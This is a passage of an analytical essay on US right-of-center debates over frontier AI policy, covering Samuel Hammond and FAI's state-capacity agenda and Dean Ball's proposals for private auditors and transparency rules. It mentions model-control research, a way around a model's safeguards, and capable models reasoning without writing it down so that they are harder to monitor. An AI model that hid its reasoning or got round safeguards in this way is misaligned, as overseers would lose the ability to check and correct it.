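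Hammond does not appear to have published a response to the June 2026 executive order or to the calls for a slowdown that Dario Amodei began in September. His August statement is the best guide to his views on both. It suggests that he would welcome cooperation between developers to slow down, and that a voluntary review limited to cyber risk would fall well short of what he wants. His November announcement describes advanced AI as an "urgent question of national readiness" but doesn't mention a slowdown.

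### Other voices at FAI

Hammond's colleagues emphasize different issues. King has pressed for more money for CAISI, and Drayson reports that a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included a request for the $100 million he recommended. Blaine Dillingham, a research fellow, argued against a pause in a public debate in Chicago. Hammond supports having the ability to slow down later, which is compatible with Dillingham's position, but the two differ more on surveillance. Hammond said in 2025 that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable and that the question was how to limit it. Dillingham has promoted a surveillance reform bill as a way to stop AI from concentrating power. FAI also published *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), an essay whose author claims to be a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy."

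FAI also trains other conservatives through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week, part-time program for policy professionals in Washington. Fellows come from think tanks, government, industry and academia, and the third cohort was finishing in mid-2026. The program's stated purpose is to help them understand AI and the debates around it, which could influence how conservatives approach the subject without committing them to Hammond's proposals.

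FAI started a legal program on June 29, 2026. The launch came 17 days after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) lists "government control and lab autonomy" among the disputes FAI expects in court. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel and a former head of AI policy at Google, runs the program. According to FAI's *Frontier Legal Defense*, the program fights "concentration of power, incumbent rent-seeking, and government overreach," a list that Cato's scholars could largely endorse. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* adds a less libertarian aim, "preserving alignment with the national interest." In October the program filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

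### How populist conservatives differ

Many conservatives who want stricter AI rules have little interest in state capacity. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a possible alliance between populist Republicans and progressive Democrats who want to curb the big technology companies and slow AI down. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a leading example of these Republicans, introduced bills in late 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors and to make employers report layoffs caused by AI. The law firm King & Spalding notes that he supported the aims of the June 2026 order but thought a voluntary scheme didn't go far enough.

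Others object to the technology itself. Smith (2026) reports in *AI loses a Dallas debate* that the writer Joe Allen told a hard-right audience in September that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants." Thayer, by contrast, argues for regulation on the grounds of market power and harm to children.

Hammond discusses some of the same changes but sees different problems in them. He expects AI to eliminate many office jobs and worries partly that tax revenue will fall as income shifts from workers to owners of capital. Senator Blackburn wanted to protect creators from technology companies, whereas Hammond has suggested that society may have to give up its present understanding of intellectual property. He also describes an FAI gala where Kevin Roberts, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, was asked about superintelligence. Roberts welcomed the prospect of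 10 percent economic growth but, as a Christian, did not want humanity to become "post-human." Hammond thinks Roberts may not be able to have that growth without humanity becoming post-human.

These differences affect policy. A law that protected children from chatbots and broke up the largest technology companies would not fix the slow government agencies that concern Hammond. Populists would have good reason to distrust a consortium in which those companies cooperate while shielded from antitrust law.

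### Would a stronger state misuse its power?

Libertarians object that officials will turn new powers against their opponents or use them to help favored companies. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), Thierer and Thielman attack Sanders's bill, which they say would give the federal government "significant control." The worry also applies to Hammond's proposals.

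The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic lends the objection some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. FAI saw the danger of political control early. In February 2026, its podcast *The Frontier*, with Hammond as a guest, discussed why nobody should let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "tune your AI."

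Hammond replies that a weak state doesn't protect liberty either. If government can't provide security, private companies will, and the Constitution restrains them much less. The Fifth Amendment stops prosecutors from forcing a suspect to testify, for example, but it wouldn't stop an employer from secretly using an AI lie detector on a recording of a worker's face. When critics of pacing appealed to liberal principles in 2026, Hammond called abstract appeals to liberty "non-responsive to the crisis at hand" and answered that liberalism itself began when people deferred to a higher power to avoid killing each other.

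This is a good answer to the claim that weakening the government is enough to keep people free. It doesn't show that a stronger government would restrain itself, and some of Hammond's own examples suggest it wouldn't. The United States was not a weak state in 2001, yet he thinks it overreacted to terrorism, and he notes that officials have since used some of the new security measures against domestic threats. He had also hoped that DOGE, Elon Musk's project to overhaul the federal bureaucracy, would modernize government, but by 2025 he called it a "huge mixed bag" and acknowledged that it was partly a tool for carrying out the president's agenda.

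The objection applies less to some kinds of capacity than to others. More testers at CAISI would help the government understand new models without giving it new power to block them. The government can also overreach without new capacity, since the Commerce Department already had the export-control powers it used against Anthropic. Better expertise might make such decisions less arbitrary, though it can't stop an official who wants to punish a company.

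Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor also requires a society strong enough to resist the state, and Hammond's proposals do less to strengthen society. Frontier Legal Defense and Dillingham's work on surveillance would help more with that. But lawsuits are slow, and Anthropic had its models back within three weeks, before most courts could have decided a case.

Hammond also responds to the charge that regulation protects incumbents. He argues that safety tests cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million, so they won't keep out a rival that can afford the computing power. This argument is convincing for the testing rules he proposed in 2024, but it doesn't cover the consortium he proposed in 2026, which would let the leading developers set standards together and coordinate delays. Those companies have the most to gain from holding back competitors. Hammond would keep the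 antitrust exemption narrow and pay for independent testing, but he doesn't explain how smaller developers would get a say.

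## Dean Ball's position after the AI Action Plan

Dean Ball worked with Hammond at FAI and shares his worry that government isn't ready for advanced AI. But he wants private auditors to do most of the checking of developers, and he distrusts the secret testing that the Trump administration set up in 2026. He spent five months at the White House in 2025 as the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan.

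### Frontier risk in the Action Plan

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. Most of it is about building data centers, spreading the use of AI and selling American AI abroad, but a few passages deal with frontier risk. CAISI was to test frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's research agency would lead a program on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on controlling models. Federally funded laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan placed no new legal duties on frontier developers. States with burdensome AI laws risked losing federal AI funding, but the plan made an exception for prudent laws that don't unduly restrict innovation.

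In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ball said he had written the plan both for the officials of 2025 and for the same officials a year or two later, when he expected them to take AI more seriously and read it differently. One passage refers indirectly to the military taking over the country's data centers in a national emergency, in wording so dull that few readers noticed. He regretted that the plan had little on governance, though he said many in the administration would have resisted including more, and he thought rules for developers were a job for Congress. Still, he wished he had included more "here's how not to panic" advice for when AI became frightening.

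Ball estimated that the administration had carried out 30 to 40 percent of the plan in its first 11 months. Outsiders can't check the figure, because some of the work is classified. It is also a count of items on a list, and the successes he named were mostly in energy and military use of AI. CAISI, which was central to the plan's testing program, was in trouble by then.

### From skeptic to advocate of safety rules

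Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, convinced him that AI was advancing quickly. He still called himself a "regulation sceptic" in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on problems such as AI risk. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, but thought a model was unlikely to turn against humanity on its own. His main fear was that early rules would lock in "some suboptimal dynamic." Once a law is in place, companies and officials adapt to it, and a bad choice becomes hard to undo.

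He therefore favored letting courts develop liability case by case. A judge rules on the facts of one dispute, and later judges can narrow or abandon a decision that works badly. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which is too late for a pandemic. Ball mocked the idea that holding a terrorist liable would be enough, saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He thought AI companies were responsible for reducing the well-known dangers of misuse beforehand.

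Transparency laws suit this position because they commit the government to very little while it learns. Ball wants a federal version of them. He also supports preemption in general, but thinks its advocates are targeting the wrong laws. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois don't create a patchwork, because they use "remarkably similar" language on transparency. He does see one in the hundreds of state laws on deepfakes, in rules on algorithmic pricing, and in Illinois's ban on AI mental health services, which he thinks could make it illegal for a chatbot to comfort a sad user. Thierer, by contrast, wants Congress to override state rules on frontier models in particular.

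In early 2026, the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk turned Ball against the administration he had served. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes him calling the episode part of a "death rattle of the old republic." He later said he would have resigned over it if he had still been in government. He argued that the Pentagon could have dealt with its concerns in many less damaging ways, even if they were justified.

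On May 4, Ball and a co-author from the other party, who had worked on AI policy under a different president, published a joint appeal for a strategic plan that both parties could support. In its opening, carried in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), they warn that AI poses "immediate risks to national security" and could overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government. This diagnosis is close to Hammond's argument about state capacity and far from Ball's position eight months earlier, when his main worry was regulating too soon.

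### The argument about de facto licensing

When Trump signed the June 2 order on testing frontier models, Ball argued that its voluntary program would become compulsory in practice. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington foreign policy think tank CSIS, instead treated the order as evidence that the White House had "little appetite to regulate" AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) accepted that the order was voluntary but warned clients that the review windows and the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations."

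Within weeks the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to selected companies. Ball called his analysis "proven correct" in *What Should Be Done*, a June 26 essay in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would say "no" to every request for a general release until they had a safety standard they trusted.

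Events support part of this. OpenAI waited for the government, and when officials finished their framework in August they kept it secret, as Ball had feared. But his prediction about releases soon failed. By early July, a month before the framework was ready, Anthropic had its models back and OpenAI had approval for a broad launch. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models is also weak evidence about the order, because the Commerce Department used export controls, a power it had before Trump signed the order. Ball said as much in his podcast interview, where he guessed that officials had chosen the one tool they were sure would work.

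### *What Should Be Done*

Ball did not think the administration was wrong to worry, but he blamed officials and outside allies who had spent the previous year "singing a lullaby" about frontier risk. He regretted not fighting their advice harder from inside the White House. A draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion." Ball wrote that by June 2026 nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. Officials had hired a CAISI director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under orders to stop work.

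He also thought the restrictions were expensive. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay loses them revenue. Investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and a loss of confidence could spread to the energy and manufacturing companies that supply them. He also argued for release on safety grounds. Anthropic had launched Fable with very tight safeguards, and only heavy public use would have shown the company which ones to loosen and which to keep. Software security developed this way, but the argument is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because most software failures were survivable and a single failure of such a model might not be.

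The essay's proposals start with the safety frameworks that leading developers already publish, which describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond. California, New York and Illinois require these documents, and Ball would make the requirement federal. He admits that outsiders can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it, and that they learn little about how the company uses unreleased models.

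The second gap matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Ball says all the leading developers plan to devote much of their computing power to this, so the most important decisions may come long before a model is released. He expects progress to stay fairly smooth, because developers have used models to improve their models at least since GPT-4. But in the podcast interview he said even a 10 or 20 percent chance of a sudden jump would justify planning for one now.

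To fill both gaps, Ball would have independent organizations audit the developers. The auditors would check whether a company follows its own framework and how it governs AI systems that improve themselves. A federal agency or a council of officials would certify the auditors, much as accountants are licensed. There could be several auditors with different specialties, such as cyber risk or biology.

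Ball leaves open whether audits should be mandatory. The government could require the largest developers to pass one. It could also reward those that do, by protecting them from some lawsuits or by buying only from certified companies. He thinks the market would also push developers to get certified, because banks and hospitals would avoid uncertified developers and insurers might refuse to cover them.

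Ball would regulate the company rather than the model, partly because developers produce many models, and future ones may change daily or differ for each user. A threshold based on computing power, such as the one Hammond proposed in 2024, goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Ball still needs some way to decide which companies count as frontier developers, and the essay doesn't give one.

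The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later supports his focus on the company, because an auditor inside OpenAI could at least have examined how it contained its tests.

### Private auditors or government testers

Ball gives three practical reasons for using private auditors. They can pay staff far more than the civil service can and buy computing power quickly. They can also experiment with new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. And foreign governments may trust a private body more than an arm of the US government, which could spare American companies some duplicate regulation in Europe.

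Ball's objection to classified testing is more political. He admires the National Security Agency's technical skill and wants it to keep working with developers on threats such as foreign hackers. But he fears that officials will someday use secret standards to test models the public doesn't know exist. He compares society to a computer with many processors, all working out how to handle new technology. By his rough count, 20 people were improvising the administration's policy, and 15 of them knew little about AI. He argues that such a small, closed group makes worse decisions, and that a government that keeps the best models to itself endangers civil liberties whoever is president.

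Ball is more relaxed about testing by CAISI. *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint* quotes him as saying that mostly unclassified tests by a civilian agency are the way to stop the system from becoming a licensing regime. It is doubtful that civilian control would help, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic's models off the market. Published criteria would be a better safeguard, because a company could then show that it had met them.

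Ball says it is legitimate to criticize his audits for judging companies against their own promises. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that developers are best placed to try, and that auditors would learn enough in a few years to help write common standards. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would move faster. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, its auditors would also judge whether a company's measures adequately address catastrophic risks, though the draft gives nobody the power to make the company follow their advice.

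Ball doesn't explain who would pay the auditors. If developers choose and pay their own, they have a reason to pick a lenient one, and competition between auditors could strengthen that incentive. Licensed accountants approved Enron's books for years before the company collapsed in 2001. The profession Ball has in mind is also at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive access to non-public information.

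### Did a lack of rules lead to arbitrary ones?

Ball believes that those who resisted modest rules in 2025 helped bring about the harsh and unpredictable measures of 2026. Because they dismissed the danger, the government developed little expertise and wrote no standards. When Mythos arrived, officials who knew little about AI had to act quickly and used whatever powers they had. Ball compares this with the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration's crackdown.

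The administration's behavior in June fits this account. Ball says officials first complained that they couldn't get Anthropic's chief executive on the phone. They then cited a way around the model's safeguards, and days later they objected that the company had given Mythos to a firm with Chinese links. The firm was SK Telecom of South Korea, and Anthropic had announced the wider access weeks earlier. A published standard would have made it harder for officials to keep changing their reasons.

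But Ball himself lists inexperience as only one of three factors behind the Commerce Department's action, along with real security concerns and Anthropic's poor relations with the administration. The Pentagon had punished the company months earlier in a dispute over how the military could use its models, and frontier rules would not have settled that dispute. California's SB 53 was already in force when the Commerce Department acted, but it didn't protect Anthropic because a state transparency law doesn't limit federal power.

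A clear federal rule would prevent arbitrary decisions only if it also bound the government, for instance by guaranteeing that a certified developer could release its models unless officials proved a specific danger in court. Ball's essay contains no such guarantee. His proposal would give officials better information and a standard to cite, which should help when they act out of panic but would do much less to stop an official who wants to punish a company.

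Some on the right draw the opposite lesson, that any federal role invites this kind of control. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, described the June order as "government by bottleneck," in which a few large developers and the government decide together, using secret criteria, who gets the best models. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* makes the free-market case for leaving most decisions about AI to families, churches and businesses. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed people who had warned about AI risk for provoking the crackdown. Ball answered that the models' abilities had forced the government to act, and that people had warned early so that officials wouldn't overreact later.

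The critics have a point about Ball's own plan, because an agency that certifies auditors could withdraw its approval from one that passes a company the president dislikes. Having several auditors would reduce that danger but not remove it. Yet rejecting new rules would not have protected Anthropic either. To keep Washington from controlling releases, opponents of regulation would have to persuade Congress to narrow the government's existing export powers, which is a different campaign from blocking safety bills.

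### The move to OpenAI

On June 18, 2026, Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he was joining OpenAI. He started on July 6 as head of Strategic Futures, a small new team that works on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, jobs and the company's relations with government. He remains a nonresident fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, which called the appointment "good news for continued American leadership" in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He had come to believe that developers would make many of the most important decisions about AI, and that he couldn't understand those decisions from outside.

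Ball said he would not have taken the job at OpenAI without the freedom to write what he likes. Nobody there approves his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and he may disagree with the company in public. He listed some exceptions, including lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans.

Critics see a conflict of interest. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) linked Ball's appointment to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that tracks officials' ties to industry, profiled him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* gives critics further evidence, because he wrote it after accepting the job, while the government was holding back an OpenAI model, and argued for quicker releases, standards based on companies' own frameworks and possible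 protection from lawsuits. In the essay he disclosed the job and his tie to Fathom, a group that promotes independent audits. But he also named METR and the auditing institute AVERI as foundations to build on, and his online biography lists both among the organizations he advises.

The dates are evidence against the idea that OpenAI bought his opinions. He had been writing about private auditors since around the end of 2024, and in early 2026 he defended Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. He also disagreed with his future employer about the June order, which OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called "an important step forward." They agree on most other points. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of that document lists transparency rules modeled on the state laws, independent audits and a stronger CAISI. A harder problem is that readers can't tell when he has left out something he learned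 at work.

His views have kept changing since he joined. In June he was "pretty skeptical" of slowing AI development, although he liked the idea of the Federal Trade Commission promising not to treat narrow safety agreements between companies as cartels. That summer he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that Hammond also supported. In September he suggested to Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that developers might hold back advances in intelligence for six to 12 months while they work on making models easier to monitor. The most capable models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to check. He warned that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab by the government." He also said he had never liked the Action Plan's title, because he doesn't think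 of AI as a race.

His writing for OpenAI is mostly about who will hold power. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the August essay that launched his team's blog, he argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If machines can do that work, he argues, governments may no longer need popular consent, even if elections continue. He wants collective action against a "small but serious category of risks," kept as narrow as possible. He rejects both extreme decentralization and control by a single company or state.

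He predicted at Harvard in October that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis," according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *The Silent Consensus*, the version of his remarks he published on November 18, describes a series of overlapping emergencies. The current one comes from AI's ability to find software weaknesses. He expects other abilities that can help or harm to follow, each setting off a rush to put it to good use before malicious actors exploit it. If he is right, Congress has little time to set up the audits he proposes. He wrote in June that passing the law and training the auditors would be slow, and until they are ready, officials will respond to each new emergency with the powers they used against Anthropic.
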